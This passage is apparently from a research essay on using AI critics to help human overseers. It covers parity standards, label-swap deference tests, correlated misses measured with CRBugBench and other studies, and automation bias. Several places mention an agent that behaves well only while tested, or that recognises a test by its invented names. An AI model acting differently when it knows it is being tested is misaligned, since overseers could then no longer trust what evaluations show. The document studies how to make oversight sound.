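On this view, keeping people involved is not automatically safer, because human overseers can leak secrets, collude with a misaligned agent or make mistakes. The researcher expected the capability condition to be easier to verify than the trust condition, because developers can watch agents work and compare the results with those of human staff. Trust is harder to verify because an agent could behave well only while it is being tested.

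One objection is that AI should have to meet a higher standard than people because we know far less about AI systems. The researcher largely agreed, and conceded that an agent might have a flaw that is hard to notice and possibly catastrophic. In the researcher's view, though, agents need only behave as safely as people would during the task, while the checks that establish this should probably be much more strenuous than any that people face.

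The argument is about replacing researchers, so applying it to critics is an inference. For a critic, the capability condition would cover how many flaws it catches and how much it defers. The trust condition would require that a critic that defers little in a label-swap test also defers little when it reviews a real chief scientist's work. This might not hold, because the critic might recognise a test from its invented names and tidy examples.

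Stricter checks could make a large practical difference. Companies rarely give a new reviewer a label-swap test before trusting their judgement. Suppose we know that experts have a deference of 0.20. We test a critic on 100 flawed items under each label, and it flags 80% under the junior's name and 65% under the senior's, for a deference of 0.15. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.27, so the critic could easily be more deferential than the experts. Ruling that out at the usual 5% level would take about 420 flawed items per label, assuming the score stayed at 0.15.

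Requiring strong evidence also moves the human-parity standard closer to the stricter one. A critic whose true deference was exactly 0.20 would pass this test only about 5% of the time, however many items it reviewed. Unless the test allows some leeway, a critic has to be somewhat better than people to prove that it is no worse.

In addition to good average behaviour, the 2025 argument requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with each other than they would be with the failures of human overseers. Otherwise, a persuasive bad idea could spread through a group of identical agents when a person might have noticed and stopped it. A system can therefore fail this comparison with humans even if each agent matches a human overseer.

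### How AI reviewers compare with scientists

Kim and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether AI reviewers have reached human level. They collected 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals, and their original human reviews. Three AI reviewers reviewed the manuscripts as first submitted, with access to supplementary files, any submitted code and a web search that blocked the publishers' sites. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviewers.

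The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that got the highest rating on all three measures.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
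| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.009), while the other two models were indistinguishable from that reviewer. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human but did better overall because their correct criticisms were more often significant.

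GPT-5.2's apparent lead on the combined measure reflects the quality of its average comment, which is little guide to how many flaws it catches. The human reviewers were not limited to five criticisms, and in total the top-rated humans' criticisms received 544 of the highest combined ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's. An overseer worried about missed flaws might therefore prefer the human reviewer, even though an author who wanted only useful comments might prefer the model.

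Newer models can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Kim and colleagues used the scientists' ratings to build an automated benchmark in which another model judges. GPT-5.4's criticisms were good 94% of the time, up from 89% for GPT-5.2, but it raised only 27% of the good points human reviewers had made, down from 32%.

The models' criticisms were also much more alike than the human reviewers' were. Kim and colleagues paired each reviewer's criticisms with those of every other reviewer of the same paper and used a model to decide which pairs made the same point. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers did, compared with 5% from a human and an AI reviewer and 21% from two AI reviewers. Replacing one of several human reviewers with a model would therefore hardly reduce the variety of comments, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot. Three AI reviewers together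 commented on 83% of the places in a paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

The models also made criticisms that no human reviewer had raised. These were 26% of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of them to be correct. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's equations against its code, which the scientist didn't do regularly because it takes so long.

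On the other hand, the scientists described 16 recurring weaknesses, most commonly unfamiliarity with a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that the research centre CERN keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to release it. In other cases the models criticised papers for omitting material they contained. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, overlooked a whole calibration procedure.

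Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people rather than replace them. A model can match the best individual human reviewer on the quality of its comments, but a panel of such models falls short of a human panel. The experiment also didn't vary the authors' names, so it doesn't show how much AI reviewers defer.

PRISM comes closer to measuring catch rates. Phan and colleagues compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 papers from three machine learning conferences. The table shows the average share of known flaws that each found.

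| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| Human reviewers | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found about twice as many critical flaws as people did, while three of the systems found fewer than people. A general claim that AI reviewers have reached human level would be wrong for most of these systems, and it would understate Reviewer2's performance.

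Phan and colleagues compiled their list of flaws from the criticisms in human and AI reviews, using a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to discard the invalid ones. The list omits any flaw that every reviewer overlooked, so all the percentages are probably too high. A system that writes long, exhaustive reviews also adds more flaws to the list and then gets credit for finding them. This could explain part of Reviewer2's lead, although experts who checked a sample of the model's validity decisions agreed with 78% of them.

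Phan and colleagues regard another result as the strongest evidence against replacing people. Human reviewers found significantly more critical flaws in papers that the conferences rejected than in those they accepted, while none of the AI systems did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the conferences used the human reviews to make those decisions. Even a reviewer with excellent judgement would match the decisions less closely if their reviews played no part in them.

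### How to test for parity

Many researchers test whether a model can replace human judges by measuring how often it agrees with them. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced a set of model conversations called MT-Bench, helped establish this approach in 2023 by showing that models' judgements correlate strongly with people's. The approach is convenient for tasks such as rating answer quality, where there is often no correct label to check against. But a raw agreement rate is hard to interpret because people also disagree with each other. A rate of 70% might be poor on an easy task but as good as any human's on a hard one.

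Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. At least three people and the model judge the same items, typically 50 to 100 of them. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, work out how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
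2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person (ρ_model), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_model > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the fact that the model is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

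Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. So the test allows the model to fall furthest behind when it replaces experts, who cost the most. This suits labelling data on a budget, but it is odd for oversight, where organisations use experts because mistakes are serious.

None of the six models tested passed on MT-Bench without example answers in their prompts. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. From these two numbers alone, someone might have concluded that the model was as good as the experts. Other researchers have since used the test to justify relying on a model. For example, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model judge beat two of three graduate students on 120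 questions, with ε at 0.1.

The allowance ε is a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall the experimenter will accept. Without one, it is easy to mistake a non-significant difference for proof of equality. Suppose experts catch 60 of 100 flaws and a critic catches 54 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the critic could be anywhere from 8 points better to 20 points worse. The critic would fail a test with a 5-point margin because the data can't rule out a larger shortfall. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) makes this mistake when it treats non-significant differences between a model judge and human evaluators as confirmation that the two are "statistically equivalent".

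*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin that depends on the task. The test repeatedly draws three human judgements per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement within the group falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%. In the main experiment, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Every text model passed on a dataset about restaurant reviews, and none did on one about persuasion. A critic that matches people on one kind of work may therefore fall well short on another.

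The margin grows with human disagreement, so the test is easier to pass when people hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. This is a problem for open-ended reviews like those in the *Nature* experiment, because two scientists who read the same paper seldom make the same criticisms. The test would have to use a narrower decision, such as whether to approve the work.

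### What agreement with people can hide

A more basic problem with using agreement tests to evaluate a critic is that they count a human mistake as a correct answer whenever enough people make it.

Suppose three expert reviewers check 100 flawed programs by senior engineers. All three flag the same 70 and approve the other 30 because they trust the engineers' names. One critic gives the same verdicts as the experts, and another correctly flags all 100. The test by Calderon and colleagues measures how often a critic agrees with the other experts at least as well as each expert does. The first critic gets a perfect score of 1. The second scores 0.70 because it disagrees with the experts on 30 programs. It trails every expert by 0.30, more than the 0.20 the test allows, so it fails. A critic that caught 10 of the 30 overlooked flaws would score 0.90 and pass, but it would still rank below the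 first critic, which caught none of them.

This is a general property of the test. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when judges choose between fixed categories, the highest-scoring model possible always gives the majority's answer. That is reasonable if most people are right about most items, but reviewers often miss most of the flaws in a piece of work. If three reviewers each catch 30% of flaws independently, at least two of them catch the same flaw only 22% of the time. A critic that copied their majority vote would get a perfect score but catch fewer flaws than any one of them, though it would also raise fewer false alarms. Agreement is therefore a poor test of whether a critic meets even the human-parity standard.

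Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test based on human judgements. When they simulated such a bias, their test still passed fewer than 5% of the models that were less accurate than people. This is reassuring for an organisation that wants to avoid critics worse than its staff, but it does not help with a critic that is exactly as good as the staff and has the same blind spots, because a parity test is supposed to pass such a critic.

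They also checked their test on images with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people labelled 94% of these images correctly, so the result shows that agreement is a good guide to accuracy where human errors are rare. Errors are much more common in most reviews of difficult work.

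Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the habit of reporting agreement as a reason to replace human ratings. Kim proposes a design in which a model rates everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the model's ratings are less predictable. This keeps people involved and provides a running check on the model. Applied to an AI critic, the design would still leave in place the blind spots that the critic shares with the people checking it.

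A better test of parity uses work whose flaws the experimenter already knows. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple language task, deciding whether "they" refers to one person, several people or people in general. It scores human and model answers against the correct ones, so a model gets no credit for repeating a human mistake, and it sets a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points of accuracy.

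*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long solutions to harder problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. On some of these tasks the expert baseline beat every model tested, so parity was still a demanding standard there. The notes on each error also let researchers check whether a critic found the real flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on oversight has checked only whether the final verdict was right, and a critic can reject a bad solution for a mistaken reason.

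If experts compile a list of known flaws by reading existing work, it includes only flaws that experts can recognise. Planting flaws partly avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows where they are even if no reviewer would have found them. But planted flaws may not resemble those that occur naturally.

Work with known flaws would also be suitable for a matched label-swap test of experts and a critic. Suppose the confidence interval for the critic's deference minus the experts' ran from −0.04 to 0.03. With a margin of 0.05, the critic would meet the human-parity standard, because the interval rules out the critic being more deferential than the experts by 0.05 or more. The critic would fail the stricter standard, which requires the whole interval to be below zero.

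## When the critic and the overseer miss the same flaws

How many flaws get past both the critic and the overseer depends on how many each misses and whether they miss the same ones.

### How two miss rates combine

Let m_c be the share of flaws the critic misses and m_h the share the overseer misses. If the misses are independent, the share that both miss is m_c × m_h. Otherwise, it is m_c × m_h plus the covariance between their misses.

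To find it, score each flaw 1 if a reviewer misses it and 0 if they catch it. The critic's score times the overseer's score is 1 only for a joint miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of this product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance, in turn, is the correlation between the two scores (ρ, "rho") times their standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), which gives:

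joint miss rate = m_c m_h + ρ √(m_c(1 − m_c) m_h(1 − m_h))

Suppose the critic and the overseer each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 9% of flaws get past both. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, the figure is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. With a critic that misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the overseer, only 12% get past both. The first critic loses its advantage over this one once its ρ exceeds about 0.14.

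The critic can only help with flaws the overseer misses. If the two miss flaws independently, the critic catches 70% of those. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, it catches 35%, even though its overall catch rate is still 70%. At ρ = 1, it catches none.

The formula assumes that the overseer acts on every correct flag and reviews the work as carefully as they would alone. Neither is guaranteed, partly because the critic's report can anchor the overseer's judgement.

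### How a shared label causes joint misses

Two reviewers who defer to the same sources will tend to miss the same flaws, even if they never communicate. Suppose half of all flawed work carries a trusted label, such as a senior engineer's name. The critic and the overseer each miss 20% of flaws in work without the label and 50% in work with it, so both have a deference of 0.30. Within each group, their misses are independent.

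The critic and the overseer both miss the same flaw in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases without the label and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% with it, an average of 14.5%. If the critic ignored the label and missed 20% everywhere, the share missed by both would fall to 10% on labelled work and 7% overall. The table also shows the result if 90% of flawed work carries the label, as it might at a company where one well-regarded coding agent writes most of the code.

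| Flawed work with the trusted label | Joint misses, deferential critic | Joint misses, critic that ignores the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 22.9% | 9.4% |

Correlation explains less than half of this. When half the flawed work has the label, each reviewer misses 35% of flaws on average, so independent misses would produce a joint rate of 12.25%. The shared label raises that by 2.25 points to 14.5%, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.10. If the critic ignores the label, the joint rate falls by 7.5 points, of which 2.25 come from removing the correlation and 5.25 from the critic missing fewer flaws. Most of the benefit would therefore remain even if the overseer's misses were unrelated to the label.

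A low correlation can also be misleading. When the share of labelled work rises from 50% to 90%, ρ falls from 0.10 to 0.03 while joint misses rise by more than half. If all the work had the label, ρ would be zero and a quarter of flaws would get past both reviewers. The label would make both reviewers lenient about everything, so it would no longer separate items that both tend to miss from items that both tend to catch. An organisation that measured only ρ could conclude that shared deference was harmless when it was causing the most joint misses.

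### Why joint misses alone don't justify the stricter standard

Supporters of human parity can rightly point out that joint misses would also be 14.5% if the company replaced the critic with a second engineer who deferred as much. The calculation shows that deference by any second reviewer increases joint misses, but it gives no reason to demand more from a critic than from a person.

Supporters of the stricter standard therefore need a further premise. They could argue that critics learn from human judgements, so the flaws they miss overlap with those an overseer misses more than a colleague's would. They could point out that a company has many engineers but often only one critic, whose bias affects all the work in the same way. Or they could argue that reducing a critic's deference is easy enough that there is no excuse for leaving it at the human level.

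Extra overlap between the critic's misses and the overseer's would matter a lot if it existed. Suppose a second engineer's misses have a ρ of 0.10 with the overseer's, as in the example, while the critic's have a ρ of 0.25. If the engineer and the critic each miss 35% of flaws, the engineer and overseer both miss 14.5%, while the critic and overseer both miss 17.9%. The critic would have to miss only about 26% of flaws to do as well as the engineer. Matching the engineer's miss rate would then be too low a standard for the critic, even if equal deference caused no additional harm.

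### Do AI critics miss what people miss?

The best evidence on this comes from real bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a benchmark that includes 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Half contain a bug that human reviewers pointed out before the change was added to the project. The other half contain a bug that reviewers missed and that someone reported and fixed later. AI agents reviewed each change without being told it had a bug, and got credit if one of their top five comments identified it.

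In the table, joint misses are bugs that both the human reviewers and the agent missed, as a share of all 1,000. The values of ρ follow from the formula.

| Critic | Found, of bugs people caught | Found, of bugs people missed | Joint misses | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 31.8% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 26.7% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 17.9% | 0.17 |
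| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 27.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 26.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 25.5% | 0.17 |

Every model did worse on the bugs that people had missed, so AI and human misses overlap, but only moderately. Claude Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that had escaped human review. Of all the bugs, 17.9% escaped both the model and people, compared with the 14% expected if their misses had been independent.

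There is also no sign that the overlap with people grows as models improve. Joint misses fell by almost half between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, mainly because the newer model missed fewer bugs. The standard error of each ρ is about 0.03, so most of the differences in ρ between models are too small to interpret.

Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and bugs that make software unreliable. These different strengths make a critic more useful than you would expect from its overall catch rate.

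These values of ρ warrant caution. The bugs that escaped review may have been harder to find for anyone who only reads code, since many came to light only when people used the software. Yang and colleagues also used an automated method to trace each later bug to the change that introduced it. When the method picked the wrong change, the agent had nothing to find, which would look like a joint miss. However, in a manual check of 40 bugs from both halves, 37 were genuine and detectable from the available context.

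A third problem works in the opposite direction. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found, so the true overlap could be considerably higher than the table shows. If there were another 200 bugs that both the human reviewers and Opus 5 missed, ρ would be 0.34 instead of 0.17.

The agents also did much worse, by as much as 25.5 points, on 800 changes from two large private codebases at one company. Finding bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project. An overseer who has worked on the project for years may have that knowledge, and could then catch many of the extra bugs the critic misses.

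Yang and colleagues did not vary authors' names, so their results can't show how much of the overlap in missed flaws comes from deference. But they did find that agents trusted what authors wrote. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, yet every model approved the change. A human reviewer reads the same description, so an author's confident claim can mislead both the human and the AI, as a trusted name can.

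### How much people's misses overlap with each other's

To show that critics overlap with an overseer more than a colleague would, researchers also need to know how often two people miss the same flaws. An experiment from 1986 suggests that this overlap is far from zero. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

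Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

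The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those cases, which gives a ρ of 0.59 for that pair. Many other pairs never failed together.

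This overlap arose without a trusted label or common training on human approval. The students named similar parts of the task as the most difficult, and Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among the causes. But Knight and Leveson believed none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. Clearer instructions might therefore do little to make reviewers' misses more independent.

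The experiment was limited because it used one small program, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and writing code is a different task from reviewing it. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these supporters had misdescribed it. The original paper concluded only that several versions used together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

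A second reviewer can still help when its misses overlap with the first's. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which has AI agents write programs from the same missile specification, makes this point about redundant software. In the example with two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws, a critic with a ρ of 0.5 reduces undetected flaws from 30% to 19.5% if the overseer stays as careful as before.

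It can be impossible to show that misses are independent when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. The same would apply to an organisation that relied on a critic and an overseer to catch a catastrophic flaw expected only once in many millions of changes.

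None of these experiments had two people and a critic independently review the same flawed work, so none directly tested whether a critic and a person miss the same flaws more often than two people do. In the *Nature* study, a person and an AI reviewer made the same criticism slightly more often than two people did. This is only weak evidence of extra overlap, because it concerns what reviewers noticed, and two reviewers who rarely make the same criticism can still miss the same flaws.

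A forecasting study also hints that people and models share biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three language models with human forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models mostly overestimated the chance of an event on the same topics as people did (r = 0.87). Spiro concludes that models probably inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation is based on five topics and isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). On later questions it was −0.28, which is far from significant. This is too little evidence to establish extra overlap between people and models in forecasting or in code review.

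### Can a critic reveal its trainers' mistakes?

Even without a direct measurement, there is reason to think that training could give a critic the same blind spots as human reviewers. The panel of three experts described earlier approved 30 of 100 flawed programs because they trusted the engineers' names. If developers rewarded a critic for matching the panel's verdicts, it would learn to approve the same 30. With perfect training, ρ would reach 1, and the critic would be no use to the panel.

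A sceptic raised a version of this problem in response to the 2025 argument for handing safety research over to AI agents. The sceptic imagined a foundation whose staff believe that human-level AI is decades away. They want an AI that would tell them if this belief rested on social conformity, but they can train it only on their own material and judgements. When they hold essay contests for criticisms of their views, the judges always give the prize to someone who argues that the danger from AI is even smaller than they thought. It is hard to see how an AI that learned from these judges' approval could tell them they were wrong.

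The researcher who had made the argument agreed that rewarding a model for telling people what they want to hear would fail, and proposed training agents to imitate how people improve their views over time instead. Developers would check whether an agent responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and it isn't deceiving them, they could let it work on a problem for much longer than people can. Its conclusions should then be about as good as the ones those people would reach given the same amount of time.

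In the foundation's case, the judges would assess how an agent weighs evidence instead of rewarding conclusions they like. They would preferably do this on questions where they have no strong opinion, and then accept the conclusions the agent reaches. This would help if the judges' errors come from a few cherished beliefs, but much less if social conformity also distorts their idea of sensible reasoning.

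The researcher expected most of the agents' ability to come from training on tasks whose answers developers can check, with human judgement shaping a final stage for tasks that are harder to check. Another participant asked why anyone should trust good performance on checkable tasks to carry over to uncheckable ones. The researcher thought they disagreed mainly about the final stage, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

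How strongly the objection applies to critics depends on the work they review. Developers can plant a bug in a program and reward a critic for finding it. They can also train critics on bugs that escaped review and later caused failures, like those in half of CRBugBench. In both cases, the correct answer doesn't depend on the judgment of a panel of engineers, so the engineers' deference doesn't have to enter the training data.

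Sometimes even the panel's approval is enough, because people can often recognise a flaw they would not have found. An engineer who overlooked the "/safedir_old" problem would probably agree that it was a flaw once a critic explained it. A critic rewarded for convincing explanations could therefore find flaws that its trainers miss. This works only if the trainers judge those explanations fairly, because if they dismiss valid criticisms of senior colleagues' code, the critic learns to stop making them.

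The objection is strongest where nobody can plant a realistic flaw, wait for a failure or recognise a good criticism. This may be true of broad arguments about the safety of a new AI system. The panel's opinion could then be the only guide available, and a critic that matches expert judgement could repeat the experts' mistakes. Extra overlap between the flaws the critic misses and those the overseer misses is therefore plausible for such arguments, but the case for it is weak for code whose behaviour can be tested.

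### One critic for all the work

A company's engineers differ in how much they defer, while a single AI critic has the same tendencies in every review. The differences among engineers don't necessarily make their biases cancel out. Suppose half the engineers miss 20% of flaws under a trusted label and the other half miss 80%. They miss 50% on average, so if the company pairs them with overseers at random, the expected number of joint misses is the same as with a critic that always misses 50%.

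Human reviewers and a critic can have the same miss rate but distribute their misses differently. Suppose the same kind of flaw appears in ten changes by senior engineers. If a different colleague reviews each change and has an independent 50% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Someone will almost certainly notice it, and the company can then look for it elsewhere. A critic might instead always miss some kinds of flaw and always catch others. If it misses half of all kinds, its miss rate is also 50%, but it has a 50% chance of missing the flaw in all ten changes.

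Overseers would still catch some of the flaws that a single critic misses, so the danger is greatest for flaws that nearly all overseers miss too. A single critic also has the advantage that once developers find and correct its bias, every later review benefits, whereas a company would have to change its engineers' habits one at a time. Relying on one critic is therefore a good reason to test it more thoroughly and to watch for kinds of flaw that it always misses, but a weaker reason to require that it defer less on average.

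A company could try to restore some variety by using critics from several developers. How much this helps depends on how often AI models make the same errors as one another, which is separate from how often they make the same errors as people.

In code review, combining reviews from different models worked no better than combining repeated reviews from one model. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the share of escaped bugs found from 49.0% to 53.6%. With reviews from three different models, the agent found 52.8%. The gain from repeating the same model shows that it doesn't miss exactly the same bugs every time.

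Larger comparisons also show that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

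Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. When the two models are equally accurate, this number equals ρ. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

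Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The researchers warn that people may come to rely more on AI oversight just as models' mistakes become more alike. However, they had to use multiple-choice questions because no comparably precise measure of similarity existed for free-form answers such as code reviews.

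The pattern also appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the joint-miss formula, two judges with 8% error rates and that correlation would both be wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

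Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from smaller open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.21, count as about 3.5.

The leading models' errors were almost unrelated to those of the open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07. A company that wants varied critics might therefore do better to add a weaker model than another leading one. But a more varied group can be less accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of items, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11 models, even though the mixed group had a higher effective number of independent judges.

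Wrong answer keys could explain some of these correlations. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, accurate judges would all disagree with them and appear to err together. Two judges with apparent error rates of 8% and otherwise independent errors would then have a ρ of about 0.48. This problem grows as models improve, because mistakes in the key make up more of their remaining "errors". Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers hardly affected the correlation between the open-weight judges, but those judges make many more real errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares two kinds of AI judge, also reports correlated errors and lists disagreement among human raters as one possible cause.

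Spiro reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the models' errors on each question all include the same outcome. Two forecasters who guessed at random around 50% would have highly correlated errors without sharing any bias, so the correlation is weak evidence that the models share blind spots.

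A second AI critic is probably less of an independent check than it appears, though the published correlations may exaggerate the problem. Similarity between models can also make a critic lenient when the work it reviews was produced by a model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. This leniency could make the critic miss more flaws in AI-written work, but these findings are about models, so they don't show how many of those flaws a human overseer would also miss.

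### If doing better is cheap

The remaining argument for a stricter standard doesn't depend on correlation. In the example where half the flawed work carries a trusted label, a critic that ignores the label cuts joint misses from 14.5% to 7%. If a developer could get this result with a small change to the prompt, the fact that a second engineer would defer just as much would be a weak reason not to make it.

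This is a strong argument for reducing deference, but it doesn't support the stricter standard in every case. It implies that a developer should keep reducing a critic's deference until a further reduction would do more harm than good, regardless of how much human reviewers defer. That point could be far below the human level for a critic that reviews code, or above it where false alarms are very harmful.

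CRBugBench measures missed bugs in general rather than deference, but it gives some idea of how much a simple prompt change can help. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive findings, the share of escaped bugs it found in its top five comments rose from 49% to 54%, and the cost of running the model fell slightly. However, the average number of comments per code change rose from 3.6 to 5.4, so engineers had more to read. The same prompt lowered Claude Opus 5's share from 64.2% to 62.4%, so a prompt that improves one critic may not help another.

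## How the critic and the overseer influence each other

The joint-miss formula assumes the overseer reviews the work as carefully as they would alone. But the overseer reads the critic's report before deciding, and may already have told the critic what they think of the work. Each can then make the other more likely to miss a flaw.

### When a clean review looks like clearance

Suppose a senior engineer's change contains a flaw. The critic finds some evidence of it, but not enough to meet the higher threshold it applies to senior engineers, so it reports nothing. The overseer takes the clean review as a sign that the code is sound, reads it less closely, and misses the flaw. They then approve the change with more confidence than if they had reviewed it alone.

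In the earlier example, the critic and the overseer each missed 50% of flaws in work with a trusted label, so 25% got past both. Now suppose the overseer relaxes after a clean review and misses 70% instead. The table shows the share of flaws in labelled work that both would miss.

| Critic | Overseer stays careful | Overseer relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential (misses 50%) | 25% | 35% |
| Ignores the label (misses 20%) | 10% | 14% |

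The critic's deference adds 21 percentage points, rather than 15, to the share of flaws missed, because a deferential critic falsely reassures the overseer more often. Even so, the overseer and critic together miss 35% of flaws, compared with 50% for the overseer alone. The critic does net harm only if its miss rate, multiplied by the overseer's miss rate after a clean review, exceeds the overseer's miss rate without the critic. A critic that missed 80% of flaws in senior engineers' code would do net harm, since 0.8 × 0.7 is 56%.

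Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. It is unclear how common this bias is among people who oversee AI. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether people who rate AI outputs tend to ignore AI assistance or rely on it too much. It also notes that auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable work may struggle to stay attentive.

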